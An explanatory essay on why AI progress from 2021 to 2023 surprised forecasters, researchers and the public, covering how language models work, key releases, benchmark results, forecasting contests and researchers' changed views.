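# Why AI progress from 2021 to 2023 surprised researchers and the public, and the long history behind it

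## What changed in AI between 2021 and 2023?

Between 2021 and 2023, a handful of companies released artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could write essays and computer programs, answer exam questions or draw pictures from captions. Most of them were language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Researchers had been developing the underlying methods for about seventy years, but the systems improved faster than professional forecasters, most AI researchers and the public had expected.

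### How a language model works

The language models of this period are neural networks, programs made of many simple units linked by adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large model has billions of them. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the parameters on its connections, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters' values. A procedure runs the network on one batch of examples after another, and each time shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the answers less wrong.

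Text enters the network in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which splits into seven tokens. The common words stay whole, the full stop is its own token, and the rarer name becomes "Lei" and "den". Splitting rare words lets a fixed-size vocabulary cover names that were not in the model's training data.

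Suppose the network receives only the first five tokens, "Leiden is beautiful in". It returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.2 for "summer", 0.15 for "spring", 0.1 for "the" and almost 0 for "sat" (these figures are invented). The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. If it added "summer", a full stop is now fairly likely to come next. A language model produces all its text by repeating these steps, whether it is writing a sentence or a computer program.

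The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. Much of the skill in using the early models was in finding a prompt whose natural continuation was what the user wanted. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives the example "The translation of 'cat' in French is", where the most likely next word is the translation.

Training relies on the same kind of guess. If the next token in the training text is "summer", the procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.2 gives about 1.61, 0.8 gives about 0.22, and 1 gives zero. The average of this figure over a great many tokens is the loss, and a lower loss means the model predicts text better. Training then adjusts the parameters so that "summer" gets a little more probability in similar contexts. Nobody has to label the examples, because the correct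 answer is the next token in the text, so developers can train on almost any writing they can collect. This first and most expensive stage is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. According to Bowman, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took roughly 20,000 times as much compute as training the company's first GPT model in 2018, although the two have nearly the same design.

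A low loss means that a model predicts text well, but not necessarily that it is useful. To measure usefulness, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing systems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a benchmark called HumanEval from 164 programming problems, which they wrote by hand so that the answers would not already be in the training text. In one problem, the model must write a program that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Counting starts from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. An answer is correct only if the program runs and passes a set of tests, on average 7.7 per problem.

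### The main releases

GPT-3 predates the period, but two of the systems of 2021 were offshoots of it, so the list begins there.

- May 2020: GPT-3, from the San Francisco company OpenAI, could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples. It had 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor GPT-2 was over 100 times smaller and mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).
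- January 2021: DALL·E, a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, produced pictures from captions where GPT-3 had produced only text. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes how the model treats caption and picture as a single stream of tokens and writes out the picture's tokens one after another. It could combine ideas that rarely meet, though it often muddled the colours when a caption named several objects.
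- June and July 2021: GitHub Copilot suggested whole lines or entire functions while a programmer typed. GitHub (2021), a company that hosts programmers' code, opened it to a limited number of testers. The model behind it was OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, as Chen and colleagues reported, and GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex found a working program for 70.2%.
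- April 2022: PaLM, from Google, wrote working programs without the extra round of training on code that Codex had needed. It solved 26.2% of HumanEval, a figure that appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The largest version had 540 billion parameters, and Google did not open it to the public, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts.
- April 2022: DALL·E 2 made pictures that could pass for photographs. Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, showed a corgi on a beach that had taken a one-line command. The system could also alter an existing picture on a written instruction and adjust the shadows and reflections to match, an ability that the technology site TNW listed as new. When evaluators compared it with the first DALL·E, 88.8% preferred it for photorealism, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*.
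- August 2022: Stable Diffusion, from the company Stability AI, did similar work on a home computer. It is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The "crucial difference" from DALL·E, wrote Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, was that the company released the whole thing, for anyone to download. On an ordinary graphics card it needed a few seconds per picture, by the figures in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.
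- November 2022: ChatGPT held a conversation, answered follow-up questions and could object to a false premise. OpenAI (2022) illustrated this with a request to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. An earlier model, InstructGPT, played along and reported that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.
- March 2023: GPT-4 accepted pictures as well as text and scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Both percentiles are OpenAI's own estimates.
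- March 2023: Claude, the first chatbot from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came out on the same day as GPT-4, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot* (2023) reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) offered two versions and promised fewer harmful answers, which was a difference of degree.

Claude offered something more clearly new in May 2023, when Anthropic expanded its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. SiliconANGLE (2023) put ChatGPT's window at about 4,000 tokens and GPT-4's at 32,768. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) describes a test in which the lighter version of Claude was given all of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed to make Mr. Carraway a software engineer at Anthropic. The model found the change in 22 seconds.

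### Three different surprises

At least three developments in AI surprised people between 2021 and 2023, and each surprised different people, though those looking back often describe a single shock. Test scores rose quickly, models showed abilities that nobody had planned, and the products spread further than their makers had thought likely.

Language models' benchmark scores rose sharply between 2021 and 2023. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, with one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Codex solved 28.8% in July 2021, or 37.7% after further training on correct, self-contained functions, and GPT-4 solved 67.0% in March 2023. Scores also rose on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gopher, DeepMind's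 280-billion-parameter model, had reached 60% by early 2022. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

Progress was still uneven. GPT-4 earned the top mark on the advanced high-school biology exam but ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Surprise at the scores was most measurable among people who had made numerical predictions beforehand, especially professional forecasters. Results from summer 2022 had already exceeded the forecasters' expectations for 2024.

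The unplanned abilities surprised a smaller group, the researchers who built and studied the models. Benchmarks missed some of these abilities because nobody had thought to test for them. DALL·E could produce a changed version of a picture when given part of it and a suitable caption. OpenAI wrote of this, "We did not anticipate that this capability would emerge". GPT-3 did better on hard problems when its prompt asked it to write out its reasoning first. According to Bowman, researchers discovered this only several months after the model was in wide public use.

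Users made such discoveries too. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues conclude more generally that even a model's creators may not know most of what it can do, since an ability may stay hidden until someone happens to type the input that reveals it.

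Part of the surprise was that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more training text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 found this remarkable. Several of them expected the trend to continue in much larger models, so not everyone in the field was caught off guard.

The spread of the products surprised the companies that made them. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. In comments from OpenAI staff collected by Willison (2025), John Schulman, one of its developers, said he had expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. For many members of the public, ChatGPT was probably the first system of this kind they had tried, so they saw several years of improvement all at once.

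These surprises could occur separately, so they need separate explanations. PaLM raised benchmark scores in April 2022, but the public could not use it. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that, according to OpenAI, had finished its main training in early 2022. The rush of users that December is therefore poor evidence of a leap in ability that month. The same organization could also predict one development well and another badly. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, but its staff had misjudged how many people would want to talk to ChatGPT.

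Seen from late 2026, the period was an early stage. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, lists 338 releases of leading models between January 2025 and October 2026, excluding image and speech models. The chatbots of early 2023 mostly gave text to a person, who decided what to do with it. The systems that van Duijn and colleagues describe can also run the code they write, browse the web and work through a task without step-by-step guidance.

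## How far did progress outrun the forecasts?

Several groups made numerical forecasts of AI progress, so the size of the surprise can be judged without relying on memory. The most useful early record comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, set up in August 2021.

### The contest of August 2021

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to how accurate they turn out to be. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks:

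- MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems
- MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects
- Something Something v2, in which a system has to recognise what is happening in short videos
- a version of CIFAR-10, in which a system has to sort small pictures into categories after someone has altered them slightly to fool it

Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over the possible scores rather than a single number, which makes it possible to tell whether those who were wrong had been confident or unsure.

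MATH was only a few months old. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), including Steinhardt, had collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one problem, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours.) The final answer has to match exactly, so guessing rarely works. When six university students each tried 20 of the problems, the one who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best language model scored 6.9% on the full test.

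Larger models seemed unlikely to raise the score enough. Increasing the number of parameters fifteenfold, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion, had raised it from 5.4% to 6.9%. If each further fifteenfold increase added 1.5 points, reaching 40% would take 22 more increases, or about 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this scale impractical and concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

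The Hypermind forecasters were more hopeful. Their central forecast for MATH rose from 12.7% in 2022 to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt himself found the last figure hard to believe. This is how the forecasts for the first date turned out:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
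| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress on video was slightly faster than forecast and progress on altered pictures slightly slower, but both results fell within the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside theirs. If the four questions were independent, forecasters with accurate ranges would miss two or more only about one time in twenty. On MATH the miss was also very large. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

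Both large misses were on tests of language models, so they don't show that forecasters underestimated AI in general. Systems were less robust to altered pictures than forecasters in the contest had predicted. A July 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found weak and inconclusive evidence that people there had expected faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites this analysis in its own review of AI forecasts.

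### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. In the announcement, *Minerva*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote that many people believed such problems would require major advances in network design and training, outside tools, or perhaps a more profound change of approach. Minerva used no calculator and no new network design. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they further trained PaLM, Google's general language model from that spring, on mathematical text. They then had it write out its reasoning and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

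The mathematical text came to 38.5 billion tokens, roughly half from scientific papers and half from web pages with formulas. Developers normally clean web pages before training on them, which often removes mathematical symbols. The Google team kept the symbols, so formulas such as E = mc² stayed intact. With one attempt per problem, the largest PaLM model solved 8.8% of MATH and the largest Minerva model solved 33.6%.

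Lewkowycz and colleagues got their model to write out its reasoning by putting four solved problems, with their steps, in front of each new one, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They did not measure how much this alone added on MATH. On other tasks, Steinhardt read Google's results for PaLM as showing that it had added about 40 points on school-level word problems and between 5 and 25 elsewhere. A year earlier, when Hendrycks and colleagues had their best model write out a full solution before answering, its score dropped from 6.9% to 5.3%. They thought this was probably because one early mistake threw off everything after it, and they expected the technique to become useful once models wrote more reliably.

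The vote added about 17 points more. For each problem, the largest Minerva model produced 64 solutions, and the program took the most common final answer. If 20 of the 64 reach the correct answer, −10, and the other 44 scatter over a dozen wrong answers, the program picks −10 even though most of the attempts were wrong. The method works because correct solutions usually agree on the final answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

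Lewkowycz and colleagues ran the same comparison at three sizes, with 256 attempts per vote for the two smaller models:

| Parameters | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva model, with one attempt per problem, beat a PaLM model more than sixty times its size. The middle one passed 40% with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the 2021 extrapolation had predicted would be necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough, but their extrapolation held everything else fixed. Suitable training text and repeated attempts could raise the score with little extra computing. Size still helped a good deal, since the largest Minerva model scored about twice as high as the smallest.

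The model might have scored well only because it had seen the answers in training. To check, the team took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the strongest majorities, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training text, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems, and the model did about as well as on the originals. Minerva's 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam also suggests that it hadn't just memorized answers if, as seems likely, the team used the May 2022 exam, which was only weeks old at the time.

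Some correct answers came from faulty reasoning. After checking 100 problems by hand, the team estimated that this was true of 8% of the middle model's correct answers, and of 30% of those on the hardest problems. If the 8% rate also held for the largest model, excluding those answers would lower its score from 50.3% to about 46%, still far above 12.7%.

### Were the forecasters to blame?

Steinhardt asked whether the contest itself had been poor. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark across all four years, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be, so some forecasters may have looked more confident than they were. Most of the forecasters were probably more used to questions about geopolitics.

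A second forecast avoided all three problems. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that let them draw any distribution. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would exceed the 50.3% Minerva reached in 2022.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, entered the Hypermind contest and published his predictions. On the MATH question for 2022, he did not use the widest distribution the interface allowed. He later said that with a more flexible interface he would have given high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The interface's limits are a better excuse for his MMLU forecast.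 He thought there was a 40% chance that, without them, the result would have fallen inside his 90% range. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent evidence.

Timing matters more than either of these. The best published score on MATH before Minerva was 6.9%. If Google had announced Minerva one day later, that would have been the official result for June 2022, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecast of 21% for the following year would then have been too low. The 12.7% forecast also underestimated what models could do without Minerva's special training, since an OpenAI model that was already open to the public scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it under the same conditions.

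In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland concluded that he had underestimated how many easy improvements were available and how many people would look for them after GPT-3. He had also given too little weight to how quickly models usually improved on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, an earlier test of language understanding, models had passed the human score in about a year and a half. The second mistake reflects worse on the forecasters, because they could have checked this history in 2021. Models had been tried on MATH in only a few ways by then, so their low scores were weak evidence of how hard the test would prove.

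### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes his method, which took one hour-long meeting with his research group. They first extended the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85% after another year at that rate. On other benchmarks, though, progress had usually slowed after a sudden large gain, so Steinhardt guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of the old rate, which gave 71%.

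The group then listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed how much each would raise its score. The most promising was a better way to choose among its attempts. When the 62-billion-parameter model made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt reached the right answer with sound reasoning on more than 68% of the test, but majority voting selected the right answer on only 43.4%. This approach also gave a forecast of about 71%, assuming a large organisation took up the work. Steinhardt allowed for the chance that none would, then raised the forecast towards the Metaculus figure of 74% and settled on 73%.

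For MMLU he predicted 82%. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 72.5%, which he thought simple arithmetic was enough to show was too low. Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, had the best overall score, 67.5%. But on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. Using Minerva for those 19 subjects and Chinchilla for the other 38 would already have given 74.2%.

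The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters gave a fairly narrow range that included the MATH result, but they missed badly on MMLU again. They had a month longer than Steinhardt, and his forecasts were public by then.

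Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. He could account for roughly 18 of the 19 points gained:

- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and the amount of training text
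- 2 points from more training data overall
- a loss of 1 point because the model had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva

He had foreseen most of these, but he had forgotten that the next model would also have more training data and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some ways. A better method of choosing among attempts did appear and added about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded it because the developers had trained it on prohibited material.

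Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill, and Steinhardt was judging a contest in which he had a stake, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". The second year was also easier to forecast than the first. By July 2022 it was clear that MATH scores could jump, and the gain that followed was less than half of Minerva's. Some of the results may even have existed already. One participant in Hypermind's second round skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

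In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH in June 2025. By then the leading models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset, and MATH was no longer useful for comparing them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of forecasters from this period was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered questions about a range of threats to humanity, including AI, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither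 the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much.

Minerva appeared while the tournament was under way. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' early forecasts had a 95th percentile of only 55% for MATH in 2024. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Unlike the 2021 forecasters, they could therefore take a recent, large miss into account when they made their final forecasts.

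By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, calculated the probability each group had given to the results that occurred. Four of these results concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

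Percentages as small as these are hard to compare by eye. One remedy is to convert them into bits, a unit in which each halving of the probability adds one. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. A probability of one quarter carries two bits, and in general a probability p carries log₂(1/p). The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a probability of 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Since log₂(43.5) is about 5.4, the gold carried 5.4 bits, slightly more surprise than five heads in a row. The AI experts gave it 8.6%, or about 1 in 12, which comes to 3.5 bits. (Metaculus uses the similar word "surprisal" for something else: the total probability that a forecaster gave to values they thought likelier than the true one.)

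| Result | Superforecasters | Bits | Experts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25.0% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |

The bits add up to about 15 for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts, but these totals overstate the surprise because the four results were not independent. General improvements in language models raised all four, so someone who had learned in 2022 how well models would do on MATH would have been less surprised by the rest. The experts were closer on every question, so their lead over the superforecasters does not depend on the totals.

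The Olympiad gold was the biggest surprise for both groups, and it was hard to foresee even after a large correction. Before Minerva, Lifland's median date for an AI system to win gold was 2047. After Minerva came out, he moved the date to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

The experts may have forecast AI better because they understood it better, or because experts lean towards optimism about the technologies they study, and we cannot tell which from these results. Such optimism would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology, where they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did but were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that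 year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individually, the members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Institute's explanation is that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

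That limits how useful the finding is for AI, because a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend from small models to larger ones and concluded that 40% on MATH was out of practical reach. In July 2022, Steinhardt extended the trend in MATH scores over time, which gave an estimate of 85% within a year, 15 points too high.

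## Which researchers said they were surprised, and had they judged the systems correctly?

Forecasters recorded numerical predictions that anyone can check, but the well-known researchers who said that AI had surprised them mostly did so afterwards, in interviews. These researchers were right that the models would soon be much better, but some observers overrated what the models of 2023 could already do. The critics described those models' faults more accurately but expected many of the faults to last longer than they did.

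### Four people who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind drew the most attention. He, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their research on neural networks. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). When he left Google that May, he told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

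One reason was the pace of progress. Hinton suggested comparing the systems of five years earlier with those of 2023 and projecting the difference forwards. The other reason was a new view of how the models learn. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain. But GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though the largest language models had at most about one trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he concluded GPT-4 might learn in a better way than people do.

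Hinton's explanation was that digital copies can pool what they learn. Developers can run many copies of a network with identical parameters and train each on different text. The training program combines the parameter changes computed for each copy and applies them to every copy. If one copy is trained on chemistry and another on law, both end up with some knowledge of each. People cannot share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections, so one person has to put it into words and another has to learn it. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

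This is a fair description of training, but not of what happened when people used GPT-4. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience", so a conversation with one user had no effect on the other copies unless OpenAI later used it in training.

The claim about a better learning algorithm is weaker. GPT-4 may have stored more knowledge per connection than a brain does, but it needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hinton pointed out that a pretrained model can pick up a new task from a few examples as quickly as a person can, but that comparison leaves out the pretraining. Babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than language models do, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*.

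Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, that GPT-4 reasoned less well than people, and that he expected its successors to improve quite fast. The exam results below support his comparisons with people, and the 2025 Olympiad gold supports his prediction.

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He explained to WNYC Studios that he and others had seen an "unexpected and rapid rise" in the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In written testimony to a US Senate committee that July, he said many leading researchers, himself included, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could be a few years or decades away. He was more measured than Hinton about the danger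 and warned that too much fear can be paralysing, but he knew of no solid argument that ruled out risks as large as Hinton feared.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of GPT-3. In The Economist in June 2022, he described asking it nonsensical questions. One was when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered that this happened in October 2016. He took such answers as evidence that the model had no idea what it was talking about. GPT-3 did have this weakness, but OpenAI was already reducing it. Five months later, ChatGPT objected to the false premise that Columbus had reached America in 2015.

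By mid-2023 Hofstadter's view had changed. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near the human mind. Now part of him thought machines would overtake people in five years, and part of him thought twenty. He found this terrifying and said it felt as if his core beliefs were collapsing.

His reason went back to a program he had written in the 1960s, which made sentences by choosing words at random to fit a grammar, so its words did not correspond to anything. He believed that words have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, and he thought the new chatbots' words now did so to a great degree. If so, he reasoned, there were also ideas and some thinking behind the words, and perhaps a degree of consciousness.

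Hofstadter also would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network without loops, and signals pass through a language model only from input to output. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* replied that there is a loop, because each new token is added to the text that the model processes on its next run. They disagreed about how much information comes back this way. One reader compared it to a person writing down thoughts and rereading them.

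Hofstadter still did not trust the chatbots. He mentioned a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. In an article quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities. He had mainly changed his view of how soon such faults would disappear.

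In 2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level exam for American high-school students, without special training on its questions. He chose biology because he thought it required critical thinking. Gates expected the work to take two or three years, but OpenAI finished in a few months, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*. The model answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. It also wrote answers to six open questions, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark, according to an essay by Gates quoted in OODA Loop.

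OpenAI probably started much closer to the target than Gates realised. It reported that GPT-3.5 scored a 4 on the AP biology exam, and the models in that series had finished their main training in early 2022. Gates had underestimated the existing models as well as the speed of progress. He has not since decided that he overreacted. In the summer of 2026 he warned that AI would bring "one of the most turbulent times in human history", according to Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026).

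### How far to trust these accounts

People who have just changed their minds describe their earlier beliefs from memory and may exaggerate the contrast. In March 2023 Hinton said the low end of his old estimate was 20 years, and in May he said it was 30. He may have been answering slightly different questions, one about general-purpose AI and the other about AI smarter than people. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* quotes him as saying in 2025 that ten years earlier he "didn't believe we'd get here". These statements all imply that progress was faster than he had expected, but they don't establish how much faster. Gates's account is more reliable because he chose the exam before the model took it, though his guess of two or three years also comes from an essay he wrote afterwards.

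Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it seemed to readers who knew only his public criticism. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind* dates his private worries to 2014 at the latest, and he had told a room of about 20 Google engineers that AI research terrified him. He had mocked the models in public while privately fearing where the field was going, and those two views are consistent.

The press is also more likely to cover a famous researcher who changes his mind than one who doesn't. Researchers who had expected rapid progress in 2020 had no change of mind to announce three years later. LeCun, who did not share Hinton's alarm, appeared mainly as the dissenter in the coverage, where he disputed whether intelligent machines would dominate people. The accounts are not fully independent either, since Hofstadter mentioned watching an interview in which Hinton expressed regret about his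 life's work. These few cases show that the pace surprised some people who knew the subject very well, but they don't show how many, and they are poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do.

### GPT-4's exam results

Much of the excitement in March 2023 came from a table of exam scores. OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 exams written for people, then estimated what percentage of human candidates each model had beaten. Some of the results were these:

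| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions test (GRE), verbal | 63rd percentile | 99th |
| Bar exam | 10th | 90th |
| College admissions test (SAT), mathematics | 70th | 89th |
| Law school admissions test (LSAT) | 40th | 88th |
| AP calculus | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| GRE, writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP English literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
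| Codeforces, competitive programming | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 improved greatly on exams that reward wide knowledge and short chains of reasoning. It did not improve on the two writing exams in the table, and its score on the AMC 10 fell. It scored 30 out of 150 on that contest, which is the expected score for someone who guesses every answer, since there are 25 questions with five choices each and a correct answer earns six points.

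Users also noticed a smaller difference than some of the exam results suggest. In a blind comparison of answers to 5,214 real prompts, people preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. This was a clear improvement, but in the remaining cases they preferred GPT-3.5's answer or rated the two equally.

The bar exam, which American law graduates have to pass to practise, received the most publicity. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the exam, which gives equal weight to multiple-choice questions and written work. OpenAI claimed that this score was around the top 10%, but Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that it gave no source for the claim. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and the nearest substitute is a set of charts from Illinois, where a score of 300 beat 90% of the candidates in February but only 70% in July.

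The gap exists because many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. GPT-4 scored around the 68th percentile when compared with the July candidates.

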